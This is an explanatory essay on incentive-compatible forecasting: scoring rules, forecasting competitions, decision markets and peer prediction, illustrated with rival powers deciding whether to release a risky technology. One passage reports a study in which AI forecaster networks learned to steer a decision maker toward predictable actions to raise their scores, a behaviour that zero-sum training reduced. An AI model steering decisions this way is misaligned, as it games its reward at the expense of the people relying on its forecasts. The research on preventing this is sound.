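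A proper rule may also give a forecaster too little reason to investigate. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50 percent, and costly research would move the estimate to either 25 or 75. If payments must lie between 0 and 1, the Brier score makes the research worth only 0.0625 to a forecaster who is indifferent to risk. A rule that pays 1 for naming the right side of 50 percent makes it worth 0.25. Liu and Saona show that, within such limits, the strongest incentive to do research always comes from a rule of this kind, where all that matters about the report is whether it is above or below the starting belief. But such a rule pays the same for reports of 60, 75 and 90 percent, so the powers would give up an incentive to state the exact figure.

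### Paying in lottery tickets

The powers can avoid the limits of money payments by rewarding forecasters with chances to win a fixed prize. A forecaster who reports a probability of q gets a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of the prize if the event happens and a 1 − q² chance if it does not. The overall chance of winning is then one minus the expected Brier penalty. A forecaster can only win or lose, so anyone who prefers a higher chance of winning should report honestly, however much they dislike risk.

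*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether people respond to these incentives as the theory predicts. In each of ten rounds, a random draw selected a red or a blue urn. Undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh saw the odds of red, such as two in ten, and reported how likely red was, so they could answer honestly by repeating the odds on the screen. The experimenters told every group that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning $8, but showed only some groups the exact chances attached to each report. Each group had about 60 people.

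| | Saw the exact chances | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| False reports, all odds | 41.5% | 21.7% |
| False reports, odds other than 50–50 | 52.8% | 20.3% |
| Participants honest in all ten rounds | 15% | 50% |

People who saw the incentives gave false reports about twice as often, and those reports leaned toward 50 percent. Risk aversion did not predict who would do this. The researchers suggest that some participants wanted to hedge and others struggled to combine the two chances of winning into one. If the true chance of a red urn is 80 percent, reporting 70 percent lowers the chance of winning from 96 to 91 percent if the urn is red, but raises it from 36 to 51 percent if the urn is blue. That looks like a good trade, but it reduces the overall chance of winning from 84 to 83 percent.

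Results from other groups also suggest that the incentives themselves caused the false reports. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning cut false reports at uneven odds to 39.8 percent, still nearly double the rate among people who had seen no figures. Among participants who learned about the payments only from feedback after each round, false reports rose from 21.7 percent to about 34 percent. In a separate test that didn't mention beliefs, 162 people chose directly among the lotteries, and most did not choose the one with the best chance of winning.

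The same trade is even more tempting when a risk is small. A power that believes the risk is 1 percent can report 11 percent, which raises its chance of the prize from about 2 percent to 21 percent if there is an accident and lowers it only from 99.99 percent to 98.79 percent if there isn't. The lie lowers its overall chance of the prize by one percentage point and puts its report above the 5 percent bar.

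Governments have analysts who can do this arithmetic, and they would have more than $8 at stake. The experiment also used odds no lower than 20 percent, so it cannot show how people treat a 1 percent risk. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper incentives produced better reports than improper ones or none. They also found that only 24.5 percent of reports were false when participants got a short verbal account of how the lottery worked, without the table of chances. Rival powers, though, would probably calculate the table themselves before agreeing to the rule.

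### A prize for the best forecaster

Proper scores stop rewarding honesty if the powers use them only to pick a winner. Suppose a single prize goes to whichever of A and B has the better Brier score. If both are honest, A reports 2 percent and B reports 4 percent, so B wins only if the accident happens, which it thinks is 4 percent likely. If B reports 1 percent instead, it wins if there is no accident, which it thinks is 96 percent likely. A then has reason to report an even lower figure. With three powers and ties broken at random, they can all end up reporting zero. Each then has a one-in-three chance of the prize, and a power that alone reported a higher figure would win only if the accident happened.

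Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, prove that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can hold infinitely many different beliefs, so some false reports must do just as well as the truth. They also describe how the winner of a 2017 competition to predict US college basketball games exploited this problem by modeling both the games and the rival entries, then searching for the submission most likely to win a prize.

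Their remedy is a lottery in which each contestant starts with an equal chance, which rises with its own score and falls with the average score of the others. A contestant cannot change the others' scores, so it does best by maximizing its own expected score, and it does that by reporting honestly. But when the lottery covers a single rare event, good forecasters are barely more likely to win than bad ones. If all three powers are honest and no accident happens, A's chance of winning is 33.4 percent and B's is 33.3 percent. With many independent events, the organizers can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster is then almost certain to win.

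Adding events to an ordinary contest does not have the same effect. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) study a contestant who knows the true probability of every event and whose rivals know nothing and report 50 percent. The expert can win more often by reporting probabilities halfway between the truth and 50 percent. This lowers its expected score but makes the score more predictable, which protects its lead. A contestant who is behind has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate and hope for luck.

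A government that wants to seem better informed than its rival is in a forecasting contest, even if every payment follows a proper scoring rule. Monroe and colleagues find that two contestants stay roughly honest when each thinks it could win and neither can predict the other's reports or the outcomes well. Two powers with similar evidence might meet those conditions, but they would not if only the leading power had seen the test results.

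## When the forecaster also wants a particular decision

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cares only about the score does best by reporting honestly. Suppose the three powers now use their accident forecasts to decide whether to allow the release. B still loses money by exaggerating the risk, but the exaggeration may bring the ban it wants, and B will accept the loss if the ban is worth more. A stake in the decision therefore distorts reports even if the powers always see whether the accident happens and always collect what they owe one another, as we assume for now. In practice, a ban can hide the outcome, and someone has to fund the payments.

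### One report, two payoffs

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a civic ceremony. The mayor asks a weather forecaster for the probability of rain and rents the hall if it is above some threshold. But the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback from the booking. In Boutilier's model, an expert's payoff is the forecast's score plus the value to the expert of the decision it triggers. If the forecaster's estimate is just below the threshold, reporting a figure just above it makes the forecast only slightly less accurate and earns the forecaster the whole kickback.

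The distortion is easiest to calculate when the decision responds gradually to the report. Suppose the powers hold a lottery in which the chance of a ban equals the risk r that B reports. B believes the risk is p, a ban is worth γ to it, and the accuracy payment has size β. Under the Brier score, the part of B's expected payoff that depends on its report is

γr − β(r − p)².

Raising r slightly gains B γ per unit and costs it 2β(r − p) per unit. The two balance when

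r = p + γ/(2β).

If β is ten times γ, B adds five percentage points and reports 9 percent instead of 4. If β is a hundred times γ, B adds half a point. B exaggerates a little however large β is, because the first small exaggeration barely lowers its expected score but raises the chance of a ban as much as any later one of the same size.

The Brier score shifts B's report by the same amount whatever B believes, so powers that know γ/β can subtract the shift and recover B's estimate. This works less well for A, which wants release and so lowers its report. If β is ten times γ, A would report zero whether it believed the risk was 1 percent or 4 percent. Under the logarithmic score the shift is r(1 − r)γ/β, which is much smaller when the risk is small. For the same β and γ, B would report about 4.4 percent and A about 1.8 percent.

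The lottery keeps reports fairly honest but leads to poor decisions. If B believed the risk was 50 percent, the powers would still allow the release nearly half the time. A sharp bar would avoid that, but it would give a power whose estimate is close to the bar much more to gain from a small lie.

### Deducting the value of the decision

Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the decision is worth to them. If renting the hall earns the forecaster a $500 kickback, the mayor deducts $500 whenever the forecast leads to renting it. The deduction cancels the kickback, leaving only the score, so the forecaster does best by being honest.

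For an event that either happens (x = 1) or doesn't (x = 0), the payment for a report of q is

G(q) + (x − q)G′(q) − b(d, x).

The first two terms are a proper score built from a convex curve G, as in Savage's construction. The last term is the value of decision d to the expert when the outcome is x. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes an expert with a stake in the decision honest has this form.

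An expert who expects to lose money after the deduction would rather not report. An expert who thinks the decision maker already favors the right decision may also prefer to keep quiet. To guarantee that experts always participate, the decision maker may have to pay as much as the difference in value, to the expert, between the best and worst decisions. For A, that could mean receiving the full value of a release in exchange for accepting a ban. Boutilier therefore recommends consulting experts who share the decision maker's interests, have little at stake, or can be compelled to answer, but rival powers meet none of these conditions.

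The rule also requires the decision maker to know what the expert gains from each decision under each outcome. A company usually has a rough idea of what a division head would gain from a new research project, which is Boutilier's example in the later conference version of the paper. C would find it much harder to work out what a decisive technological lead is worth to A.

If C's figure for the stake could be wrong by δ, a power can gain up to δ by lying. Under the Brier score, a lie that moves the report by Δ loses the power βΔ², so no power will lie by more than √(δ/β). To keep every lie within one percentage point, β must be at least 10,000 times δ. C can do better by concentrating the curve's bend near the bar, because only a lie that crosses the bar changes the decision.

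C cannot rely on A to report its stake honestly, because A gains by understating what a release is worth to it if the powers charge for a release, and by overstating that value if they compensate it for a ban. In preliminary work with the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, Boutilier found that a decision maker who always makes the best decision cannot, in general, get honest answers about both the stake and the forecast.

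Keeping the bar secret would help somewhat, since B could not be sure how far to exaggerate. But B would still exaggerate if it had a good guess of where the bar was, and powers that negotiated the bar together already know where it is.

### Why no budget is large enough

Wüthrich and colleagues prove that a decision maker who does not know the experts' stakes in a decision cannot guarantee that accuracy payments will outweigh them, however large the finite budget. The result applies when the experts' interests are intrinsic, meaning that the experts already hold them and do not get them from a briber. For any decision rule and any payments that would keep a disinterested expert honest, some combination of beliefs and stakes will still produce the wrong decision, as long as the ideal decision depends on what the experts believe.

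In their linear example, the decision is an amount proportional to the experts' average estimate. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the decision can be wrong by

(γ/β) · ℓ²/n.

Here β is the total budget for accuracy payments and n is the number of experts. The slope ℓ is how much the decision would change if the average estimate rose from 0 to 100 percent. Each expert's stake is now how much that expert values one more unit of the decision, and γ is the sum of the stakes' absolute values.

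A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose each expert faces a Brier penalty of size β/n, and one of them has a stake of c in the decision. Raising its report by Δ moves the decision by ℓΔ/n, which is worth cℓΔ/n to the expert, but adds (β/n)Δ² to its expected penalty. The expert therefore gains most by exaggerating by Δ = cℓ/(2β). If all the experts exaggerate in the same direction, the decision moves by (γ/β) · ℓ²/(2n) in total.

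Suppose the decision is how long to delay, and each percentage point of average risk adds one year, so ℓ is 100. Let the total accuracy budget be 100 times what the forecasters would jointly gain from one extra year.

| Forecasters | Combined stake | Extra delay if all want a longer one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 powers | γ | 17 years |
| 300 experts | γ | 2 months |
| 300 experts, each with as large a stake as one power | 100γ | 17 years |

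The three hundred experts do better only if their combined stake is no larger than that of the three powers. Recruiting more people does not help if each one adds another large stake, or if the three hundred work for the three governments and report what they are told. A government that directs a hundred experts and pays their penalties has the same incentives as a single power with a third of the budget at risk.

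Wüthrich and colleagues also design a payment rule that comes close to the best possible result for a family of such decisions. It penalizes false reports most heavily where the decision is most sensitive to them. The decision maker can reduce the distortion further by limiting any one expert's influence on the result, or by making the decision less responsive to the estimates, though the decision then also responds less to real danger.

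A sharp threshold is the hardest case. If the ideal decision jumps by an amount d at some point, then for some beliefs and stakes the actual decision will be wrong by at least d/16, whatever the budget. If the decision is the chance of a ban, and it should jump from 0 to 100 percent at the threshold, that error is at least six percentage points.

### Experts who take bribes

Bribed experts are a different case, because someone has to decide the bribe is worth paying. In the flood example, a construction company profits from whatever the city spends on barriers, and it can promise an expert a share of every dollar spent. A small bribe leads the expert to exaggerate only slightly, which adds little to the spending. But the company owes the expert a share of all the spending, including what the city would have spent anyway. If the accuracy payments are large enough, even the smallest bribe costs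 the company more than it brings in, so it offers none and the experts report honestly.

Wüthrich and colleagues consider a city that plans to spend between $30 million and $130 million, depending on the estimated risk, and a company that keeps 5 percent as profit. To guarantee honesty, the city needs an accuracy budget of $100 million with one expert, $5 million with twenty, and $1 million with a hundred.

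This result could help the powers protect a panel of independent scientists against companies, or against governments that offer money. It doesn't address the interests of A and B themselves, which exist without anyone paying for them. The model also assumes that influence takes the form of a payment tied to the decision, but a government that can end a scientist's career doesn't have to pay for every extra year of delay.

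### Moving the bar to allow for exaggeration

If C does know how much a power has at stake, it can predict the exaggeration and set its approval threshold to offset it. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove that a stricter threshold can then produce the same decisions as honest reports would. In their model, an agent privately believes that an action will succeed with probability p and reports a probability r. The agent gains γ if the principal approves the action, but the principal wants to approve only if the probability of success is above some break-even level. The principal can choose how approval depends on the report but cannot adjust the agent's payment to cancel the stake.

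In the paper's running example, the principal breaks even at 40 percent, forecasts are graded by the Brier score, and approval is worth 0.09β to the agent. The agent will lie by up to 30 percentage points to win approval, since a lie of that size lowers its expected score by 0.3²β, or 0.09β. The principal should therefore set the bar at 70 percent, 30 points above break-even.

| Agent's belief | Cost of reporting 70% | Best report | Decision |
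|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.160β | 30% | Refuse |
| 39% | 0.096β | 39% | Refuse |
| 41% | 0.084β | 70% | Approve |
| 60% | 0.010β | 70% | Approve |
| 80% | None needed | 80% | Approve |

Agents win approval exactly when they believe the chance of success is above 40 percent. Under the Brier score, the principal should set the bar √(γ/β) above the break-even point. Under any other strictly proper score, the principal should set it where an agent at the break-even point would lose γ by lying to reach it. The principal can do this without knowing how common each belief is.

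A gradual rule can produce the same decisions. In the example, the principal could raise the chance of approval from zero at a report of 40 percent to certainty at 70 percent, as long as the chance rises steeply enough near 70 percent. A rule that raises the chance in a straight line across the whole range of reports, like the lottery over B's ban, cannot separate good projects from bad ones.

The apparent conflict with Wüthrich and colleagues' finding that a sharp bar is always open to manipulation comes from different assumptions about what the decision maker knows. Lovén and Tarkoma assume that the decision maker knows γ/β and sets the bar to match. Wüthrich and colleagues fix the rule before anyone specifies the stakes, so the rule always fails to fit some stakes.

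Even when the decisions are right, the reports are unreliable, because a report of 70 percent could come from an agent that believes anything from 40 to 70 percent. Lovén and Tarkoma show that subtracting γ from the agent's payment whenever it wins approval, much as Boutilier proposes, would restore honest reports without improving the decisions. But they also point out that accurate figures matter when someone else relies on them or averages them with other forecasts, because averaging doesn't remove an exaggeration that the forecasts share. This would apply to the three powers if they combined their reports.

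The principal also cannot easily detect the exaggeration afterwards, because a single decision about a release provides at most one observed outcome. The number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration's size, so an exaggeration half as large takes about four times as many outcomes to detect.

### Overstating and understating a 5 percent risk

Lovén and Tarkoma do not apply their theorem to rare disasters, but doing so takes only a short calculation. Suppose C alone decides whether to impose a ban, based on one other power's report, and wants a ban exactly when that power believes the risk is above 5 percent.

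If B is reporting, C should raise the threshold for a ban to 5 percent plus √(γ/β). With β at a hundred times γ, the threshold is 15 percent. If B believes the risk is 4 percent, it would have to overstate the risk by 11 percentage points to get a ban and would lose 1.21γ by doing so, so it reports honestly and C allows the release. If B believes the risk is 6 percent, it overstates the risk by nine points, loses 0.81γ, and gets the ban, which C would also have wanted.

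The bar cannot go above 100 percent, so this works only if a forecaster who believes 5 percent but reports 100 percent loses at least γ. That loss is 0.95²β, or about 0.90β, so β must be at least about 1.1γ.

If A is the one reporting, C should instead lower the threshold, allowing the release only if A's report is no higher than 5 percent minus √(γ/β). But A's report cannot go below zero, so a power that believes the risk is 5 percent can understate it by at most five percentage points, for a penalty of 0.05²β, or 0.0025β. For that penalty to be at least γ, β must be at least 400γ. With a 1 percent threshold, β must be at least 10,000γ.

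So a scheme that easily deters B from exaggerating may do almost nothing to stop A from playing down the risk. If a release is worth $1 trillion to A, the Brier penalty for a completely wrong forecast would have to be $400 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

With a smaller penalty, C could still sort A's beliefs correctly by making the prize smaller. Lovén and Tarkoma show that C can do this by approving only the most extreme report, and only some of the time. If β is 100γ, C could allow the release 25 percent of the time when A reports zero, and never otherwise. A would then report zero only if it believed the risk was below 5 percent. But C would turn down three-quarters of the releases it would like to allow.

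C also needs to know A's stake, γ, fairly accurately. Suppose C sets β at 1,600 times its estimate of γ and lowers the bar to 2.5 percent. If the stake is twice C's estimate, A will gain by understating the risk by as much as 3.5 points, so it will get its release even if it believes the risk is just under 6 percent. If the stake is half C's estimate, C will refuse a release that A believes has a 4.5 percent risk.

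These figures apply to one power reporting to one decision maker. If C averages several reports, each power's best lie depends on what it expects the others to report. With three powers, B has to exaggerate three times as much to move the average by the same amount.

### What the logarithmic score changes

Lovén and Tarkoma point out that a suitable bar exists however small β is, because the logarithmic score has no maximum penalty. For A's report and a 5 percent break-even point, the bar would be about 2.5 percent with β at 100γ, and about 0.27 percent with β at 10γ. With β equal to γ, C would have to refuse any report above about one in 26 billion. A power that believed the risk was 2 percent would then report one in 26 billion and get its release.

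A floor of 0.1 percent on reports would rule out such extremes, but β would then have to be at least 6.8γ. To make the two scores comparable, the table shows the largest penalty a power could face under each, with reports under the logarithmic score kept between 0.1 and 99.9 percent.

| Bar | Lie to deter | Largest penalty, Brier | Largest penalty, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Overstating the risk | 1.1γ | 1.1γ |
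| 5% | Understating the risk | 400γ | 47γ |
| 1% | Overstating the risk | 1.02γ | 1.02γ |
| 1% | Understating the risk | 10,000γ | 490γ |

The logarithmic score makes understatement much easier to deter, but no proper scoring rule can make it as easy to deter as overstatement. A power that understates a risk is penalized only if the accident happens. If it believes the chance is 5 percent, the penalty must be at least 20γ for its expected loss to reach γ; at 1 percent, the penalty must be at least 100γ. A power that overstates the same risks is penalized whenever there is no accident, which it considers at least 95 percent likely, so a penalty only slightly larger than γ is enough.

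## When a ban hides whether the forecast was right

The powers can't score a forecast without an outcome, and their own decision can prevent one. Suppose they forecast the chance that a release would cause a serious accident within a year. They can score the forecasts after a year if they allow the release, but if they forbid it, they never find out who was right, and the obvious course is to cancel the penalties.

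B then faces no penalty for reporting 11 percent instead of 4 if that report brings about a ban, however large β is. It risks a penalty only if the release goes ahead anyway, for example because A responds by reporting zero. B can rule this out by reporting 100 percent, which forces a ban whatever the others report, so a large exaggeration is safer for B than a small one. A has no such protection when it understates the risk, because its lie succeeds only if the release goes ahead, and the release tests A's forecast.

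Canceling penalties after a ban also gives every power a new reason to want one. If the release goes ahead, even honest forecasters expect a penalty, 0.0196β for A and 0.0384β for B. If β is 100 times γ, a ban saves B an expected 3.8γ, more than the γ it originally had at stake. A gains γ from a release but expects to pay about 2γ in penalties, so A would now prefer a ban too. Raising β to overcome the powers' outside interests strengthens this incentive. The powers could offset the expected penalty by paying a fee for every forecast they score, but the right fee depends on what each power believes, which is what they are trying to find out.

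### Decision markets

A 1999 proposal by the economist Robin Hanson ran into the same problem. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a 30 percent chance. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes how Hanson extended this to decisions. A company choosing between marketing campaigns would open a market for each one, on how sales would go if it ran that campaign, and use the prices to choose. Hanson suggested canceling all bets on the options not chosen.

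Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how a forecaster can exploit this. A company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market currently gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind two-fifths, and it pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. The last expert to report agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If this expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. The lie about wind is never tested because the company doesn't invest in it.

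The expert in this example doesn't care which investment the company makes. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that the difficulty is general. If a decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a single forecaster reveals which option is best. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats one of their examples, in which one option succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. An honest forecaster expects a logarithmic score of −0.69. A forecaster who reports a 20 percent chance for the better option gets the decision maker to take the worse one, and expects a higher score of −0.56 because its result is easier to predict.

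### Releasing a forbidden technology by lottery

Chen and colleagues prove that every option must have some chance of being taken for an honest report to be each expert's best choice. If two experts disagree only about an option that the decision maker will certainly reject, any given report earns both the same expected payment, so the same report is best for both. That report cannot be honest for both, because their beliefs differ.

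Chen and colleagues fix this by having the decision maker choose at random, give each option a positive probability φ, and divide the score S for the chosen option by its φ. For each option, the forecaster receives S/φ with probability φ, which averages out to S, as if the decision maker had tried every option. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant might grade any question, and gives more weight to questions that were unlikely to be picked, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

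In the three-power example, the powers might agree to let a forbidden release go ahead anyway with probability 1 in 1,000, and to multiply every penalty by 1,000 when it does. Exaggerating from 4 to 11 percent would then again raise B's expected penalty by 0.0049β. The powers would also lose their special reason to want a ban, because the expected penalty would be the same whether they allowed the release or forbade it.

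But the actual payments become enormous. If the lottery leads to a release, an honest B that reported 4 percent owes 1.6β if there is no accident and 922β if there is. To deter overstatement under a 5 percent bar, β must be at least 1.1γ even when everyone sees the outcome, so the largest penalty would be about 1,100γ. If the ban is worth $1 trillion to B, that penalty is roughly ten times what the world produces in a year. Halving the chance of release would double the penalty.

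In Wang and Pfeiffer's design, forecasters buy contracts in advance, so they avoid large debts. With the 1-in-1,000 lottery, a contract that pays $1,000 if the release goes ahead and causes an accident would be worth 4 cents to B. The buyer can lose only the 4 cents, but whoever runs the market must be able to pay $1,000 on every winning contract.

The added danger is easier to accept than the payments, at least in theory. If the powers forbid a release because they put the risk at 5.3 percent, the lottery adds about a 1-in-19,000 chance of catastrophe. If the technology were certain to cause a catastrophe, the lottery would add a 1-in-1,000 chance. A 5 percent bar implies that the loss from a catastrophe is nineteen times as large as the benefit of a safe release, so the lottery's expected loss is never more than about 2 percent of that benefit. The risk adds up with repeated use, however,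 and after a hundred bans there would be about a 10 percent chance that at least one forbidden technology had been released.

The powers would find it much harder to keep their word. They would have to release a technology they had just agreed was too dangerous because of a random draw, only to check a forecast. Chen and colleagues concede that such a commitment may not be credible. Forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities to be honest, but they must trust that every option has a real chance of being chosen. If B thinks there is only one chance in ten that the others would honor the draw, it expects to lose a tenth as much by exaggerating. If B is sure they would not, it again expects to lose nothing by exaggerating.

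### Giving forecasters a share in the result

A decision maker who refuses to use a lottery can still learn something from an expert. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer find that a firm that always follows an expert's recommendation can reliably elicit only the best option and the expected value of taking it. Paying for any other detail tempts the expert to recommend whatever is easiest to predict. For example, if the best option could lead to any of ten equally likely outcomes, an honest forecast of it earns an expected 0.1 on a version of the Brier score, so the expert would do better to recommend an option that is certain to turn out badly, which earns 1.

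Every payment rule that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the firm's project. An expert with a share wants the project to succeed and so recommends the best option. If the firm offers more shares at rising prices, the expert buys until the price reaches what they expect a share to be worth, so the firm can infer the expert's estimate from the price at which they stop.

C could offer B a share in the result of a release, which is a gain of G if it goes well and a loss of 19G if it goes badly. At a 4 percent risk, the expected gain is 0.2G. If a ban is worth a tenth of G to B, B will recommend release only if its share is at least half. At a 4.9 percent risk, the expected gain is only 0.02G, so even a full share would not be enough. If B does recommend release, C can infer B's estimate of the risk from the price B pays for its share. If B recommends a ban, C learns at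 most that B thinks the risk is above the bar.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when several experts advise on a project, in general none of them can be allowed to profit from its failure, so a firm must not let its advisers bet against its shares. Rival powers may already have such a stake in each other's failures. A laggard might gain if the leader's release ended in a damaging but limited failure, and C cannot stop the laggard from anticipating that gain.

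### Two forecasters in a zero-sum contest

Hudson shows that a second forecaster can remove the incentive to steer the decision toward predictable options. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. A decision that makes the outcome easier to predict raises everyone's score, and the increases cancel out. A forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than its rivals about the option the decision maker chooses.

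The main theorem also requires what Hudson calls an optimistic decision rule, under which the decision maker believes whichever forecast makes each option look best, then takes the option that looks best overall. Under this rule, if two or more forecasters all know the true probabilities, in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the option it would have chosen with full knowledge, and all the forecasts for that option are honest. The rule also keeps false alarms from succeeding. Suppose A and B both know that the risk is 4 percent, but B reports 11 percent. C believes A's honest forecast and allows the release, and B owes A an expected 0.0049β.

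Averaging the forecasts can also work with two forecasters, but the proof relies on each being able to outweigh a false alarm from the other. A fixed 5 percent bar makes that impossible, because if B reports 100 percent, the average is at least 50 percent even when A reports zero. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum contests can achieve the result.

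Hudson's concern is AI forecasters, and a small simulation tests the idea on them. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of eight outcomes for each of eight actions. Other networks learned to forecast the outcomes while a simulated decision maker acted on their forecasts. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the decision. They became more accurate about the action taken but less accurate across all eight actions, and the decision maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum training, the forecasts improved on both measures and the decision maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. In these tests the competing forecasts came from a single network, sometimes with random variations, so the experiment provides little information about rivals that hold different evidence.

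Such a contest might appeal to two rival powers because it needs no outside budget. But it removes only the stake in the decision created by the score, and A still wants a release for its own reasons. Suppose A and B both know that the risk is 8 percent. A can report just under 5 percent, and C will believe it because it is the more favorable forecast. A's expected payment to B is then 0.0009β, so A gains by lying unless β is more than about 1,100γ. B cannot prevent the release, because the optimistic rule again leaves the decision to whoever reports the lowest risk, as with the twenty nations that could each cool the earth alone.

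Honest disagreement causes a different problem, because Hudson's theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the truth. If A believes the risk is 2 percent and B believes it is 15 percent, each expects to win 0.0169β from the other if the release goes ahead, and nothing if it doesn't. This expected gain grows with the gap between their estimates. With β at 100γ, it is 1.7γ for each of them, enough to make B favor a release it considers dangerous.

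Hudson offers a safer lottery. Under the same assumption of shared knowledge, a decision maker can choose at random among only the options it would be willing to risk, give catastrophic ones no chance, and still make the choice it would have made with full knowledge. That would help a group with many acceptable options to compare. The three powers have only two options, release and ban, and if they rule out a release, they can't test the forecasts about it.

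### Forecasting a test result instead

The powers could avoid the lottery by scoring forecasts of something they will see whatever they decide. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) suggests using a private signal the decision maker already holds. Forecasters predict the signal, and the decision maker scores them against it at once and then chooses the best option without randomness.

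Suppose C has run the same secret test as in the voting example, which raises an alarm for 80 percent of dangerous technologies and 20 percent of safe ones. C asks B how likely it is that the test raised an alarm, instead of asking for the risk of a release. If B believes the risk is p and knows nothing else about the test, its honest answer is 0.2 + 0.6p, or 22.4 percent for a 4 percent risk. C can calculate p from this answer. To make C think the risk is 11 percent, B would have to report 26.6 percent, and it would face a penalty even if C then voted for a ban.

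| What the powers do after a ban | B's expected loss from claiming 11% instead of 4% | Largest possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the penalties | None | None |
| Release anyway 1 time in 1,000 | 0.0049β | 1,000β |
| Score forecasts of C's test | 0.0018β | β |
| Score forecasts of a weaker test (60% and 40% alarms) | 0.0002β | β |

The loss shrinks with the square of the gap between the two alarm rates, so a test that barely distinguishes dangerous technologies from safe ones barely discourages lying. The accuracy payments must still outweigh B's stake in the decision, which is unchanged. If A or B has learned how the test works, it may predict the result from flaws in the test that are unrelated to the danger. The powers could use other observable events as proxies if they are closely enough related to the risk.

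Wang and Pfeiffer tested the method in a simulation with two possible actions and three forecasters, whose private signals were each right two-thirds of the time. After about five million rounds of learning, the decision maker chose as well as a statistical model given every signal. The simulated forecasters responded only to their payments, and the decision maker always used its own signal honestly.

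C may not be so reliable. It could misstate the test result to reward an ally, or share it with one side in advance. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that a group without a separate decision maker could pick one member at random to fill the role, but they consider this most useful when the members want the same outcome. If A were picked, A could use its own signal to justify a release. In another version, the decision maker gets its signal from an adviser, who receives a share of the gains and must not collude with the forecasters. A third version obtains the signal from two participants by scoring their reports against each other, so the decision maker needs neither its own signal nor an observed outcome.

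## Scoring reports against one another when no answer is available

When the powers have no outcome to observe and no trusted signal to score forecasts against, they can compare their reports with one another. Suppose A, B and C each run the secret test from the voting example, which raises an alarm for 80 percent of dangerous technologies and 20 percent of safe ones, again starting from a 10 percent risk. Each reports that the technology "looks dangerous" or "looks safe". Honest reports would let them calculate the risk, which is about 31 percent after two alarms and one reassuring result.

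Rewarding agreement alone would not make them honest. If B's test raises an alarm, B thinks there is a 31 percent chance that the technology is dangerous. It therefore puts the chance that A's test also raised an alarm at 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2, or about 38 percent. A is still more likely to say "safe", so B would do best to say "safe" too.

### Paying for a prediction instead of a match

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, avoid this problem by paying B for how well its report predicts A's. Their method, peer prediction, requires a common prior, which means that everyone starts from the same probabilities. Everyone must also know how often the test errs. B sees its test result privately and reports it. A formula fixed in advance converts B's report into the prediction an honest B would make about A's report, and a proper scoring rule grades that prediction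 against A's actual report.

In the example, the formula predicts a 38.5 percent chance that A says "dangerous" if B says "dangerous", and 21.6 percent if B says "safe". Under the Brier score, B receives these fractions of β, the payment for a perfect prediction:

| | A says "dangerous" | A says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| B says "dangerous" | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| B says "safe" | 0.39 | 0.95 |

If A is honest and B's test raised an alarm, B expects a payment of 0.763β for saying "dangerous" and 0.735β for saying "safe". If B's test was reassuring, B expects 0.831β for saying "safe" and 0.802β for saying "dangerous". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and either lie lowers B's expected payment by (0.385 − 0.216)²β, or about 0.028β. More generally, B expects a higher payment for saying "dangerous" whenever B thinks A is more than 30 percent likely to say "dangerous".

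### Equilibria that reveal nothing

But if B expects A to say "dangerous" whatever A's test shows, B gets 0.62β for saying "dangerous" and only 0.39β for saying "safe". B should then ignore its own test, and the same reasoning applies to A. Always saying "dangerous" is therefore an equilibrium too, and so is always saying "safe", which earns 0.95β. Honesty earns 0.81β on average, so all the powers would earn more by agreeing to say "safe" without running the test.

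Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, prove that whenever participants choose from a finite list of reports and nobody can check the answers, at least one equilibrium reveals nothing.

The powers could instead try to make honesty the equilibrium that pays the most. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, do this by choosing the scoring rule carefully and fining each participant whenever all the others give the same report. A participant cannot affect its own fine, so the fine does not change which report is best for it. In a large group, honest participants rarely all agree, so they are rarely fined. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 participants are enough for one unfavorable prior. They also note that no adjustment can make honesty the best-paid equilibrium when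 there are only two participants.

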